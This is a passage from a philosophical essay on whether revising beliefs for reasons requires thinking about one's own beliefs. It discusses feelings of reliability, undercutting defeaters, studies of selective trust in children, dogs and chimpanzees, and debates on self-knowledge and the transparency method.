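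Boghossian grades inferences by how explicit they are. In the most explicit kind, the thinker considers her premises, asks what else she has reason to believe, sees that the premises support a conclusion, and knows which principle makes this so. He calls this "critical reasoning", and Burge's demand for self-knowledge would apply to it. The quick inference about wet streets is less explicit, and a child's reasoning during hide-and-seek is less explicit still.

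Others disagree about what the tacit state involves. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, argue that a thinker implicitly takes her premises to support her conclusion whenever rules built into the architecture of her mind guide the transition. This makes taking easy to achieve, but leaves little of the idea that the thinker has a view about her reasoning. Smithies assumes that the state must be a standing belief that the thinker can bring to mind. He points out that such a belief sometimes results from her inferential habits, since she may believe that the premises support the conclusion only because she finds that she would draw it if she supposed them true. Such a belief also lacks the vivid impression that was supposed to stop the regress.

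Smithies also describes a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" She seems to have worked out who is there, but she is unlikely to have a concept of one thing supporting another. Boghossian guesses that children acquire this concept at around three or four, when they learn to distinguish appearance from reality. If he is right, and the toddler really has worked out who is there, then her reasoning doesn't depend on having the concept.

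### Shea's feeling of reliability

Shea agrees that a purely first-order account like Kornblith's leaves something out. It can describe a thinker who uses information flexibly, but not the difference between a step that seems to her to follow and one that doesn't. In an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett, someone understands every line of a mathematical proof but doesn't see why one line follows from those before it. Training her to write the next line automatically wouldn't make her see why it follows. But Shea doubts that a tacit belief is what's missing. A background belief can't explain how a step seems to her as she takes it, and many ordinary reasoners might be unable to state the belief even if asked.

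He proposes that every inference between conscious thoughts comes with a feeling of reliability or unreliability. He compares two inferences about cards:

- If the card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom. It is green at the top. So it is red at the bottom.
- If the card is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom. It is not yellow at the bottom. So it is not blue at the top.

Both inferences are valid, but most people find the second less smooth. Shea suggests they feel less sure of the step itself, whatever they think about the cards.

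On his account, considering the premises produces both a tendency to draw the conclusion and the feeling, which then strengthens or weakens that tendency. The feeling also affects how confident the thinker is in the conclusion, and whether she pauses to think again or look for more information. She doesn't reason from the feeling, so it isn't a further premise for Achilles to write in his notebook. Shea thinks the feeling doesn't need a justification of its own. It only has to be reliable, and the thinker need not be able to check whether it is.

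The feeling would be a kind of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Shea relies on psychological research into procedural metacognition, which works without concepts such as belief, memory or accuracy. He draws on three groups of experiments:

- **Perception.** Participants watch a cloud of moving dots, press a button to report whether most are drifting left or right, and then rate their confidence. Their ratings are a broadly reliable guide to whether they were right, though rewards and strategy also affect them. When researchers intervene on the brain mechanisms involved, the ratings shift.
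- **Memory.** Before people recall something, they often have a feeling of knowing it, which predicts whether they will recall it accurately. When the feeling is missing, they may try another way of jogging their memory.
- **Reasoning.** Participants read the premises of an argument and choose the sentence that follows. Researchers measure how right the answer feels by asking for a confidence rating, by recording the skin's electrical conductance, or by offering a chance to reconsider.

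A well-known puzzle shows how the feeling of rightness can mislead. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The first answer that comes to mind for the price of the ball is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. In problems like this, the more right the first answer feels, the less people go on to reason about it. The feeling depends largely on how easily the answer came, which is often a poor guide to whether it is correct. Still, valid inferences tend to feel more right than invalid ones, and people seem to register when their first answer conflicts with logic.

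These experiments support Shea only indirectly, as he recognises. The feeling of rightness is about a conclusion and depends partly on how plausible that conclusion is, whereas the feeling he proposes is about the inferential step. The closest evidence he cites is that people doing mental arithmetic report a feeling of error when something has gone wrong. He argues that minds monitor perception, memory and answers in this way, so they probably monitor inferences too. The argument is reasonable, but its conclusion remains a hypothesis.

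Shea expects experience to adjust the feeling, so that a pattern of inference comes to feel less reliable if it leads to contradictions, if the expectations it produces fail, or if other people react badly to it. Many students arrive in logic classes ready to infer "*P*" from "if *P* then *Q*" and "*Q*". With exercises and feedback, the inference comes less easily. Reflection may need the feeling to have lasting effects. A student who has concluded that the pattern is faulty could easily use it again the next day, when she is busy with something else, unless the step now feels doubtful.

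Habit also makes thoughts come easily, which is a difficulty for Shea. The depressive man's thought of suffering follows his thought of fun without effort, and the thought of suffering never turns out to be false, since there is a great deal of suffering in the world. The transition might well come to feel reliable. Shea can answer that other people's puzzled looks would limit the feeling. He also leaves open whether the feeling is part of what makes a transition an inference, so an association that felt reliable wouldn't refute him. But it would weaken his explanation of the contrast he started with.

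Boghossian has a different objection to relying on feelings. He thinks that if a conclusion just occurs to someone and feels right, full rationality requires her to ask whether to endorse it and to lay out the reasoning that led to it. Shea largely agrees that full responsibility for one's beliefs takes reflection and concepts such as justification. On his view, the feeling gives a thinker less than full responsibility but more than a bare entitlement of Burge's kind, because she is conscious of the feeling and it affects how she reasons. Young children could have this too. Shea cites evidence of procedural metacognition in infants and animals, though he cautions that it may not involve feelings, especially in animals.

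### A sum that feels wrong

Suppose the traveller has established that her train leaves at 9:20 and the journey takes an hour and forty-seven minutes. She adds these in her head and gets 11:17. Something about the sum feels wrong, so she does it again more slowly. Twenty and forty-seven minutes make sixty-seven, or an hour and seven minutes, so she will arrive at 11:07. She had made a mistake when converting the minutes.

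Kornblith could describe her change of mind entirely in terms of times and numbers. The second sum gave her a good reason to drop 11:17, and she could respond to it without having beliefs about her beliefs. But this doesn't explain why she did the second sum. She had no new information about the train, and nothing else she believed about it counted against 11:17. Lord and Sylvan might say that the unease is part of her competence at arithmetic.

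On Boghossian's account, she tacitly took the two times to support 11:17, and when she rechecked the sum she made the rule for adding times explicit. Her unease is harder for him to explain, because an impression that the times supported 11:17 would explain why she reached that answer but not why it felt wrong. He could say that the impression was weak, which would bring his view close to Shea's. For Shea, the step itself produced a feeling of low reliability, perhaps because she has made mistakes before with sums that cross the hour. That feeling lowered her confidence and made her check. A child who could add times but had never thought about her own beliefs might do the same.

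Burge would not yet call this critical reasoning, but he would if she asked how she had got 11:17. She would have got the same answer by misreading forty-seven as fifty-seven and adding correctly. If she decides that she did this, she will go back to the timetable to correct a mistake she never made. She needs a true judgement about her own reasoning to find the real mistake, and she can't get one from the feeling, because it is much the same whichever step has gone wrong.

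Even so, she needed the feeling. Without it she would have kept 11:17, and if her mistakes generally felt right, she would keep most of them. This case supports a modest version of Armstrong's inner scanner, which produces a feeling but no belief about what she believes. Revising a belief for good reasons can therefore depend on a reliable signal about one's own thinking without depending on a second-order belief, let alone one with the special warrant that Burge requires.

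The signal also doesn't need the immunity to brute error that Burge claims for self-knowledge. A correct sum may feel wrong to someone whose mind is working normally. She then adds it up again, gets the same answer and keeps it, because her belief depends on the second sum, and the feeling only prompted her to check. In critical reasoning, by contrast, whether she keeps a belief depends on her judgment about her reasons for it, as when she wrongly traced a well-founded belief to her sister's remark and dropped it.

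## Whether discounting a bad source requires thinking about one's own beliefs

When a sum feels wrong, the traveller can check it by thinking about minutes and hours. If she learns that her timetable is last year's, it is less obvious that she can respond by thinking only about trains. Unlike the 9:20 on the departure board, this news bears only on how good her grounds are, so she seems to need to think about her belief and its grounds. Undercutting defeaters like this one therefore look like the best case for the view that revising beliefs for reasons requires second-order thought.

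### Hofmann's argument from undercutting defeat

Hofmann rejects that view, but he constructs an argument for it from undercutting defeat. He first distinguishes three things that an undercutting defeater can call into question:

- **The reason.** The evidence suggests that what the thinker relies on isn't a good enough reason. The traveller hears that the timetable is last year's.
- **The basing.** The evidence suggests that her belief doesn't properly rest on her reason. The timetable is current and she has read it, but a friend points out that she always expects trains to leave on the hour, whatever the timetable lists.
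- **The possession of the reason.** The evidence suggests that she never had the reason. Her sister, who has been with her all morning, tells her that she never looked at the timetable. It may still list a nine o'clock train, but that isn't a reason the traveller has.

Some evidence is less specific. For example, someone she trusts might tell her only that she went wrong somewhere in reaching her belief. Hofmann notes that recent philosophical work on "higher-order evidence" mostly concerns basing. One standard example is a detective who has good clues but learns that he is too sleepy to reason properly from them.

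The argument then runs as follows:

1. Anyone who can respond to reasons can form beliefs on the basis of reasons for them.
2. Anyone who can respond to reasons can also give up beliefs because of undercutting defeaters.
3. Nobody can give up beliefs because of undercutting defeaters without the concepts of belief and of a reason.
4. So anyone who can respond to reasons has the concepts of belief and of a reason.

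The conclusion follows from steps 2 and 3 alone, and Hofmann includes step 1 for contrast. If the argument is sound, a toddler without the concept of belief isn't responding to a reason when she finds the toy box empty and stops believing her toy is in it.

Hofmann denies step 2. To act rationally, a creature needs well-founded beliefs, so it must be able to form beliefs for reasons. Being able to discard beliefs on learning that their grounds are bad would help it, but it can act rationally without that ability. Hofmann uses two examples to argue that such a creature need not accumulate outdated beliefs. Liz hears the doorbell while on the phone and believes that someone is at the door now. Her belief concerns only the present, so it lapses without any further reason to give it up. Shahid hears the bell too, but he opens the door and sees nobody, which gives him a rebutting defeater. Hofmann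 suggests that small children's beliefs are mostly short-lived ones like Liz's.

He also doubts step 3. Suppose a red light comes on when a thermometer can't be trusted. Someone might be disposed to stop relying on the thermometer while the light is on, which would be a response to an undercutting defeater that didn't involve the concept of belief. Hofmann thinks an ordinary child would find it hard to acquire this disposition. If a parent tells her to ignore the thermometer when the light is on, she may conclude that the temperature is *not* what the thermometer shows, and so treat the light as a rebutting defeater. He suspects that step 3 rests on confusing what people normally need to learn a skill with what the skill itself requires.

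Hofmann may be too pessimistic about the child. If a thermometer is sometimes right when its red light is on, a child who always believes the opposite of what it shows will often be wrong. She could learn from these mistakes that she can't tell the temperature from it, which is a lesson about the thermometer rather than her own beliefs.

### Thoughts about the timetable and thoughts about oneself

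Hofmann argues that even defeaters aimed at the reason involve the concept of belief. A reason is always a reason *for* something, so anyone who thinks "that is no reason to believe it" must know what believing is. That thought does require the concept, but the traveller doesn't need to have the thought. She can think "that timetable is out of date", and she knows that old timetables are a poor guide to this year's trains. That reopens the question of when her train leaves. If her expectation rests on a competence of the kind Lord and Sylvan describe, it will weaken without her having to think of it as a belief.

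Her sister's remark does require her to think something about herself, namely that she never looked at the timetable. But that thought is about what she did that morning, and a child could think something similar about whether she had looked inside a box. Hofmann allows that defeaters aimed at possession may be an exception to his claim about the concept of belief.

The friend's remark about trains on the hour is different, because nothing is wrong with the timetable and the traveller did read it. The remark gives her a reason to reconsider only if she connects it with her own expectation and asks what that expectation rests on. A habit, such as rechecking times when she is tired, could deal with some familiar threats to her reasoning. But a habit can't explain how she responds sensibly the first time anyone tells her about this bias.

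This suggests a better reply than denying step 2 outright. Step 2 is plausible for defeaters aimed at the reason, because a thinker who could never discount a bad source would be badly placed to form beliefs at all. Step 3 is plausible for defeaters aimed at the basing. But no single kind of defeater clearly makes both steps true, so the argument doesn't show that every rational thinker needs the concept of belief.

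### How a child could come to distrust a source

Melis and Blakey think the ability to discount a bad source grows out of simpler responses to evidence. Suppose a new colleague says he will come to a meeting, join you for lunch and send you a document, but does none of them. Each time, you replace a belief with its negation, which is an ordinary response to a rebutting defeater (evidence that a belief is false). You then notice that all these false beliefs came from him and conclude that he is unreliable. The next time he promises something, you suspend judgement about whether he will do it.

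You needed only corrections and a generalisation to reach this conclusion, and young children are capable of both. Yet Melis and Blakey hold that when you suspend judgement, you are reflecting in a basic way. Melis and Monsó had argued that a thinker who responds to the thought that a source is unreliable must identify what the source provides as evidence and assess it as likely to mislead. They took these to be the two core features of reflection on reasons. If a child can do this before she can think "I believe this because of that", the change from unreflective to reflective revision is gradual.

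Children usually find it hard to explain their beliefs until they are five or six. In one of the studies Melis and Blakey cite, Rohwer and colleagues (2012) asked three- to seven-year-olds to justify correct claims that they knew, or didn't know, what was in a hiding place. Children under five gave a good justification for claiming knowledge only 23.4% of the time, whereas five- to seven-year-olds did so 85% of the time. Children found it harder to justify a claim of ignorance. Those under six succeeded 21% of the time, and six- and seven-year-olds succeeded 81.3% of the time.

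Children seem to discount bad sources earlier than this. Koenig and colleagues (2004) had three- and four-year-olds watch two adults name familiar objects. One adult was always right, while the other made mistakes such as calling a shoe a ball. Children of both ages did better than chance at saying who had been wrong. The adults then gave different names to an unfamiliar object, such as "toma" and "mido". Children who had correctly identified both adults accepted the reliable adult's name in 67% of trials. Later studies found similar results when the difference in reliability was smaller, and when several days separated the two parts of the test.

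Melis and Blakey accept that these results aren't conclusive. The unreliable adult was naming things in both parts of the test, so the children might have come to associate her naming with something negative. Kidd and colleagues (2013) used a different task. An experimenter promised three- to five-year-olds something attractive, such as new crayons, and either delivered it after two and a half minutes or failed to. The children could then eat one marshmallow immediately or wait for two. Those whose experimenter had kept her promise waited twelve minutes on average, and the others waited three. But each child had met only one kind of experimenter, so some may simply have disliked dealing with the one who had let them down.

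### Two objections to the gradual account

Melis and Blakey consider the objection that "this source of evidence is unreliable" is short for "this source of evidence *for believing something* is unreliable", so a child would need the concept of belief to have the thought. They grant that fully understanding the thought requires that concept. But a child can partly grasp what a glass is, and correctly pick out several, before she knows how a glass differs from a cup. Similarly, she might group together the things an unreliable person tells her, and treat them all with suspicion, before she understands that evidence is evidence for beliefs.

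The other objection is that a child who can articulate her reasons has a new kind of mind, even if she acquired it in stages. Melis and Blakey reply that her new ability reuses old ones. She first forms corrected beliefs in response to evidence, then uses those beliefs as evidence for a conclusion about the source. They call this procedure recursive because she applies it to its own results. They think it prepares her for thoughts about other thoughts, which are also recursive.

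This reply shows how a child might begin to reflect using abilities she already has, but a reflectivist can accept that and still hold that the result differs in kind. The account also leaves open what the child has achieved when she first distrusts the source. "What he says is often false" is a generalisation about a man, as "dogs bark" is about dogs. If she can suspend judgement because of that generalisation, her first-order beliefs are enough, and it is unclear why this counts as reflection. If she must also think of his statements as evidence, she needs something that the corrections and the generalisation don't obviously supply. A partial grasp of the concept of evidence may help her get there, but it is hard to test for. Either way, the account gives little support to the view that discounting a source requires beliefs about one's own beliefs.

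### Further evidence from children and animals

Some evidence suggests that young children are slow to distrust people. According to Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), three-year-olds kept following an adult's cues about an object's location even after she had misled them eight times. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) tested dogs, pigs and younger children in an experiment designed to rule out mere association.

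Their subjects were 36 two-year-olds, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. In each trial, a person indicated one of two screens, and the subject then searched behind one for a toy or food. The reliable person always indicated the right screen, while the unreliable person did so half the time. Both people began by crouching behind a screen, later switched to lifting a container above it, and finally used a sound. The first trials with each new action mattered most, because a subject who had merely tired of following someone's crouching would have no reason yet to ignore her lifting, while one who had concluded that she was unreliable would be suspicious of it at once.

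None of the three groups distinguished between the two people, even in those first trials. When the two later competed for the subjects' trust in new tasks, subjects chose the reliable one 49.78% of the time. But all three groups followed both people's indications less as the experiment went on, and the children's trust fell most. Blakey and colleagues suggest that some subjects may have treated the two people as a single unreliable source, but uncertainty about a complicated game would explain the decline equally well.

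The task may also have been too hard to reveal an ability that two-year-olds have. In a study described by the University of Stirling, adults consistently preferred a reliable informant to an unreliable one only when they received strong feedback. If adults can miss the difference, two-year-olds' failure to notice it is weak evidence that they couldn't respond to it if they did.

Older children do better. Schleihauf, Herrmann and colleagues report three studies in *How children revise their beliefs in light of reasons* (2022). In the first, four- and five-year-olds distinguished good reasons from bad ones, but three-year-olds did not. The third tested how 80 four- and five-year-olds responded to reasons about reasons. They were more likely to change their minds after learning something that discredited their reason for a belief, and more likely to keep the belief after learning something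 that supported the reason.

In *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* (Schütte, Mani and Behne, 2020), five-year-olds learned from two speakers before finding out which one was reliable, and still used the speakers' reliability to choose between objects afterwards. Some psychologists have proposed that children pay more attention to reliable speakers and so learn more from them. Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2024), in *The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust*, contrast this explanation with the view that children reason about what speakers are like. Differences in attention can't explain the five-year-olds' choices, because neither speaker had yet proved reliable when the children learned from them. More than half of these children also mentioned the speaker's reliability when explaining their choice.

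The most striking evidence from animals is an experiment in *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), in which 22 chimpanzees chose between two places where food might be. In one version, a chimpanzee heard something rattle in one place and chose it. The experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In another version, the chimpanzee saw food through blurry glass, and the experimenter revealed either a transparent screen or a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it. The chimpanzees switched to the other place significantly more often after seeing the stone or the picture than after seeing the leaf or the transparent screen, and the effect was similar for sound and sight. The comparison with the leaf shows that they weren't just reacting to being shown an object.

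In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) conclude that chimpanzees evaluate conflicting evidence metacognitively, "within a reflective process". The stone experiment doesn't require such a strong conclusion. A chimpanzee that sees the stone can think that a stone was rattling, and then it has no particular reason to expect food there. This resembles the traveller's thought that her timetable is out of date. Hofmann suggests that some animals form beliefs for reasons but can't respond to undercutting defeaters. The experiment makes it harder for him to defend his denial of step 2 by appealing to animals. If the chimpanzees have beliefs but not the concept of belief, we should give up step 3 instead.

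### Whether such behaviour only tracks reasons

Reflectivists can accept all these findings. McDowell and Boyle could say that the chimpanzee changes its behaviour when its reasons change, but doesn't respond to them *as* reasons. They could say the same of a three-year-old who ignores the adult who called a shoe a ball. On this view, she has learned whom to ignore, but she can't ask whether she ought to believe what that person says.

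Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, sympathise with Melis and Monsó but raise a related difficulty about the evidence, which they call the Acquisition Problem. In a study by Takaoka and colleagues (2015), dogs stopped following a person's pointing after that person had pointed to empty containers, but they followed a new person's pointing. Melis and Monsó took this to be consistent with the dogs thinking that the first person was unreliable. Niederl and Virányi reply that the first person's pointing had disappointed the dogs several times, and that these disappointments alone could explain their reluctance. The problem arises whenever an animal learns that a source is bad by being let down by it in the same way as in the test.

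They propose two kinds of experiment that would avoid it:

- An animal could watch how others react to an informant who has never misled it. If it then distrusts the informant, its own disappointments can't be the explanation.
- An animal could learn separately that two tunnels lead to food, that one of them is opaque, and that a person competes with it for food. Being opaque is no advantage until the competitor is watching. The test is whether the animal prefers the opaque tunnel the first time it has to choose with the competitor present.

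A simple habit would be an unlikely explanation for either result. But an animal could choose the opaque tunnel because it expects the competitor to see it in the other, without considering whether anything is a reason. Niederl and Virányi define responding to a higher-order reason as tracking a change in what one's reasons support. Hofmann's red light case suggests that a creature can track such a change without thinking of it in those terms.

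The two-place experiments also can't show why a chimpanzee switches. It might take the stone as evidence that there was *no* food in the first location, or it might merely have lost its reason to expect food there. Letting the animal look before choosing, at the expense of a little time or effort, could help to separate these explanations, because looking is more useful to an animal that has only lost its evidence than to one that now believes the food is elsewhere. Even if this distinguished undercutting from rebutting, it wouldn't show that the animal was thinking about its beliefs.

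To test the reflectivist claim, researchers would need to compare defeaters aimed at a source with defeaters aimed at the thinker's own reasoning. Suppose some children can't yet pass tests of whether they have the concept of belief. If they discount an unreliable person the first time she offers a new kind of evidence, then discounting a source doesn't require that concept. The same children might fail to doubt their own choice when an experimenter tells them that they always choose the red box, whatever clues they see. If they could do this only once they had the concept of belief, that would support the view that only some undercutting defeaters require second-order thought. If they could do neither task until then, the reflectivist claim would look much stronger.

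A reflectivist might insist that even a child who passed the first test was only tracking reasons. Blakey and colleagues concede that if reflection grows out of unreflective responses, a less demanding explanation will probably always be available. But the reflectivist would then no longer be claiming that giving up beliefs from a bad source requires second-order thought. The child would have to lack something else, such as the ability to explain her belief or investigate it further. Being able to explain a belief does seem to matter, since *When children can explain why they believe a claim* found, as its full title reports, that children who can do this suggest better ways to test the claim.

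Thinking about one's own beliefs is also harder to avoid when a thinker has forgotten her source. Suppose the traveller read the timetable a month ago and remembers only that her train leaves at nine. If a stranger mentions that the timetable on the station wall is last year's, she may believe the stranger and still expect her train at nine. For the news to change her mind, she has to suspect that she got the time from that timetable.

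## How accurate self-knowledge must be for critical reasoning

Suppose the traveller who has forgotten her source comes to suspect that she got the nine o'clock departure from last year's timetable. She may have inferred this from a photograph of the timetable on her phone. Such evidence can mislead even a careful person. Gertler thinks self-knowledge based on it can still be used in critical reasoning. Burge thinks critical reasoners also need self-knowledge that can't go wrong while their minds are working properly.

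### Two jurors and a prosthetic arm

Gertler defends empiricism, the view that people's warrant for beliefs about their own minds comes from evidence or a reliable process. Burge described a juror who sees that his belief is badly supported but can't give it up. Burge meant the example to show what goes wrong when someone knows his own belief only as an observer would. Gertler calls this juror the detached juror and adds a deliberative juror for comparison.

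Both jurors discover in the same way that they believe the defendant is guilty. They picture him, notice that he strikes them as guilty, and infer that they believe he is. Both then review the prosecution's case and realise how weak it is. The deliberative juror's belief disappears at once. The detached juror has to repeatedly imagine the defendant asleep in bed at the time of the crime until the belief fades. The way they learned of their beliefs can't explain this difference, because it was the same for both. Gertler concludes that what matters is how a thinker's reasons affect her belief, not how she knows she has it.

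Gertler finds the same contrast in bodily movement. Sebastian Gallegos, a US Marine corporal, lost an arm in Afghanistan. Before the injury, he could simply salute when an officer came in. With his new prosthetic arm, he has to think about flexing a biceps he no longer has, so that the nerve signal will bend the elbow. Gertler says people occupy the "agential position" on doing something when they can do it directly on the basis of their reasons. With enough practice, Gallegos could occupy that position on saluting again.

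The agential position isn't enough for critical reasoning. Someone could train herself to believe whatever she found comforting, until comfort changed her beliefs directly. Gertler therefore holds that a person reasons critically about her beliefs when she keeps or revises them directly on the basis of appropriate reasons, such as evidence. Taken alone, this definition would also cover the traveller's glance at the departure board, so the reasons presumably have to include a judgment about the belief itself.

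Gertler thinks this gives Burge the connection he asked for between a verdict and the belief it concerns. The connection is immediate, because the deliberative juror doesn't need to do anything else to lose her belief. It is also rationally necessary, in that she would violate a norm of reason if she accepted the verdict and kept the belief.

Her example does show that a person can observe a belief without losing control over it. In ordinary life, a friend might point out that you keep hurrying to reach the shop by six, and you realise you have been assuming it closes then. When you remember that it changed its hours last month, you drop the assumption. You learned about your belief from someone else but gave it up without a struggle.

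### Whether a mistaken verdict gives a reason

Sorgiovanni replies that Gertler has shown only that a verdict can cause a thinker to give up a belief without any intermediate step. The verdict may still not give the thinker a reason, within the outlook that contains the belief, to give it up.

Suppose the traveller concludes from the photograph that her belief about the train rests on last year's timetable. In fact it rests on a call she made to the station the evening before and has since forgotten, and she photographed the timetable only for the map beside it. Her verdict is reasonable, and it makes her give up her belief as quickly as the deliberative juror does. But her grounds for the belief were good. Sorgiovanni argues that if all self-knowledge were observational, any verdict could go wrong in this way.

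Sorgiovanni concedes that normative directness is not a condition on all critical reasoning. He imagines noticing from his own behaviour that he believes someone has wronged him. He can think of nothing the person has done to warrant this belief, so he concludes that it is unreasonable. He thinks this is surely critical reasoning as Burge defines it, although the verdict lacks normative directness. He instead derives normative directness from the norm that people ought to follow their own reasonable verdicts on what to believe.

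His evidence is how people criticise one another. If someone reasonably concludes that he should not believe he was wronged, but goes on believing it and can say nothing in his defence, we can call him unreasonable on that basis alone.

This practice supports some norm, but perhaps not one that excludes observational self-knowledge. The criticism seems just as fair if the man learned of his belief by watching himself. It also seems fair when the verdict is false. Even though the traveller is wrong about the timetable, it would be odd for her to say, "My belief rests on a useless timetable and nothing else, but I'll go on expecting the train at nine."

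A referee suggested something similar to Sorgiovanni, that the norm might apply even to verdicts based on false beliefs about oneself, and that the norm itself might unite the outlook a person reviews from with the outlook she reviews. He replies that this reverses the explanation. In his view, the norm applies to a person's verdicts on her own beliefs because the verdicts and the beliefs belong to one point of view. He argues that if she could be reasonable and still be wrong about what she believed, her two outlooks would be related much as two people's are.

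Something does have to explain why the norm covers the traveller's verdicts on her own beliefs but not those on her fellow passenger's. Immunity to a certain kind of error is only one possible explanation. Gertler's agential position would draw the line in the same place, because the traveller's verdicts can directly remove her own beliefs but not her fellow passenger's. Sorgiovanni would say that a merely causal link can't turn two outlooks into one, but his comparison with two people restates that conviction more than it argues for it.

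He also argues that if a reasonable verdict settled what someone ought to believe overall, even when based on a mistake about her beliefs, then her actual beliefs would be irrelevant. This rules out a norm on which such verdicts are decisive, but not one on which they always provide some reason that other considerations can outweigh. Burge's own claim was about reasons of this weaker kind.

The traveller's verdict makes it unreasonable for her to keep both the verdict and the belief, so she has to drop one. A false verdict can do this as well as a true one, and so can a verdict based on observation. The verdict might also show that the grounds of her belief were faulty, but only if it is true. Burge wants a guarantee that reasonable verdicts about oneself will be true, and the question is whether anyone has one.

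Sorgiovanni tries to explain why a judgement about one's own beliefs, if reached by careful reflection, can't be both reasonable and false. He rejects the view that beliefs and beliefs about beliefs are two separate levels that match only if the mind is well constructed. He borrows Boyle's view that a believer is already implicitly aware of believing and makes this awareness explicit by reflecting. He adds Burge's view that memory and understanding preserve the content of the belief while she reflects. If memory or understanding fails, or she is careless, she loses her warrant for the resulting judgement.

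Sorgiovanni then considers the judgement that one is being *reasonable* in believing something. He thinks it could be false only if the thinker was wrong about what else she believed or made a faulty inference, and that in either case the judgement would not be reasonable. He may be right about whether the traveller has other beliefs that support expecting the train at nine, but he leaves out which of them her belief depends on. She can know that she believes the timetable, infer correctly that it supports nine o'clock, and still be wrong that this is why she expects the train then. The omission is serious because Burge's own example is the verdict that a belief "rests entirely on" bad premises or bad reasoning.

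### Finding out what one believes by looking at the world

If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you will probably think about international politics, not about yourself. *Eyes Directed Outwards* (Conlan, Merlo and Wright, 2020) quotes the philosopher Gareth Evans, who wrote that one's eyes are then "directed outward". Philosophers call this the transparency method: you answer the question of whether you believe something by considering whether it is true.

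Moran and Alex Byrne both think that people can come to know their own beliefs in this way, but disagree about why it works. Moran thinks it works because people are rational agents. *The Puzzle of Transparency* reconstructs his argument with the example of someone considering whether it is raining. If she is entitled to assume that her reflection on the reasons determines what she believes about the rain, she is also entitled to assume that she will believe whatever she concludes. Moran thinks that anyone who deliberates must make the first assumption. Her right to say what she believes therefore comes from her role in making up her mind, rather than from a record of past successes.

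Byrne's version, which he defends in Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), doesn't need a special right. *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* gives his rule as "If *p*, believe that you believe that *p*." The traveller reasons from the premise that the train leaves at nine to the conclusion that she believes it does. She can't reason from a premise without believing it, so her conclusion will be true, although the inference looks terrible because the departure time doesn't depend on what she believes. The conclusion will be true even if the train really leaves at 9:20, because she will still believe that it leaves at nine.

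Sorgiovanni admits that this account may escape his objection to empiricism. Beliefs formed by Byrne's rule can't be false, so the only question is whether forming them that way is reasonable. Boyle has argued that it isn't. If Boyle is wrong, an empiricist can account for self-ascriptions accurate enough to satisfy Burge without appealing to a special entitlement.

In the paper that sets out Byrne's rule, Gertler (2011) objects that this method may create a new belief instead of revealing an old one. If the traveller is asked whether she believes her train has a buffet car, she might consider the length of the journey and decide that the train probably has one. She now believes it has a buffet car, but she hasn't learned what she believed a minute ago. If she wants to review a belief she has held since breakfast, she may replace it before she has examined it. Gertler concludes that the method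 doesn't give people knowledge of beliefs they hold without having them in mind. Those beliefs are often the ones that most need reviewing.

Vidal (2019), in *El autoconocimiento de las creencias*, describes a self-deceived person who follows Byrne's rule and wrongly concludes that she believes something. The detached juror could make the opposite mistake. He considers whether the defendant is guilty, sees that the evidence is weak, and reports that he doesn't believe the defendant is guilty, although he still does. The method is most dependable for people like the deliberative juror, whose beliefs follow their assessment of the evidence.

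If people usually know their beliefs in this way, then self-knowledge is largely a by-product of reasoning about the world. When the traveller asks herself whether she still believes that the train leaves at nine, she thinks about the timetable and the board. If she changes her mind, she does so while thinking about them, before she reaches an answer about herself, so she doesn't need that answer to change her mind. The answer's accuracy also depends on how well her beliefs respond to her reasons, so in this case rational control makes self-knowledge possible. Burge instead argues from the control that reflection gives us to the self-knowledge that this control requires.

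But the transparency method doesn't tell the traveller what her belief rests on. If she tries to find out why she expects the train to leave at nine by asking why it would leave then, she will give the best reason she can think of, which is the timetable, even if her belief came from last month's journey or a telephone call. To find out where her belief came from, she has to rely on memory or other evidence about herself. Burge's critical reasoner needs this kind of self-knowledge when she learns that one of her sources was bad.

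### Mistakes that are nobody's fault

Burge has stated his immunity claim in stronger and weaker forms. Sorgiovanni (2015), in *Reconciling Content-Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, points out that in 1988 Burge called brute mistakes "impossible" in all cases of authoritative self-knowledge, but in 1996 he wrote only of "severe limits" on them. The weaker wording is easier to defend, but it allows that a reasonable verdict might occasionally fail to bear on the belief it concerns even though nothing is wrong with the thinker. Burge could then say only that verdicts *normally* bear on the beliefs they concern, and an empiricist can say that too.

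An objection often attributed to Wittgenstein is that people can be right only where they can also be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, Crispin Wright holds that error must be possible wherever people genuinely apply concepts. This is a problem for claims of infallibility, but it doesn't undermine Burge's claim about brute error, because he allows for errors due to malfunction or carelessness.

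Slow switching is more troublesome. In Boghossian's example, a man unknowingly moves between Earth and Twin Earth and picks up each planet's concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, Burge holds that such a person remains entitled to his judgements about his own thoughts throughout.

*Concepts and Introspection* uses slow switching to argue that introspection is open to brute error, as perception is. Bob acquires a new concept after a switch but systematically mistakes it for his old one. He is like a lecturer whose student Sherry secretly starts sending her twin, Terry, to class. The lecturer sees Terry every week but never realises that Terry is there. On this account, Bob similarly misrepresents what he is thinking even though his mind is working normally.

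Burge's 1988 account of self-verifying judgements provides a reply. When Bob judges that he is thinking that water is wet, he uses whatever concept he now has, so he can't attribute the old one to himself by mistake. He may still be right about each thought when he has it, even though he can't tell his new thoughts from his old ones. Similarly, the lecturer can look at Terry and say truly, "She's in my class this morning."

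Even so, Bob may reason badly if he can't compare his thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Boghossian's example of Peter, an opera fan who once saw Pavarotti swimming in a lake. After Peter has moved to Twin Earth without knowing it, he argues:

1. Pavarotti has swum in that lake.
2. Last night's singer was Pavarotti.
3. So last night's singer has swum in that lake.

Peter's first premise comes from a memory of the singer on Earth, while the second is about the singer's double on Twin Earth, so the argument is invalid, as if he had used one name for two people. He may know what he is thinking at each step, but he can't discover the mistake by reflection. This is a brute logical error, a phrase from the title of Collins (2008), *Content Externalism and Brute Logical Error*.

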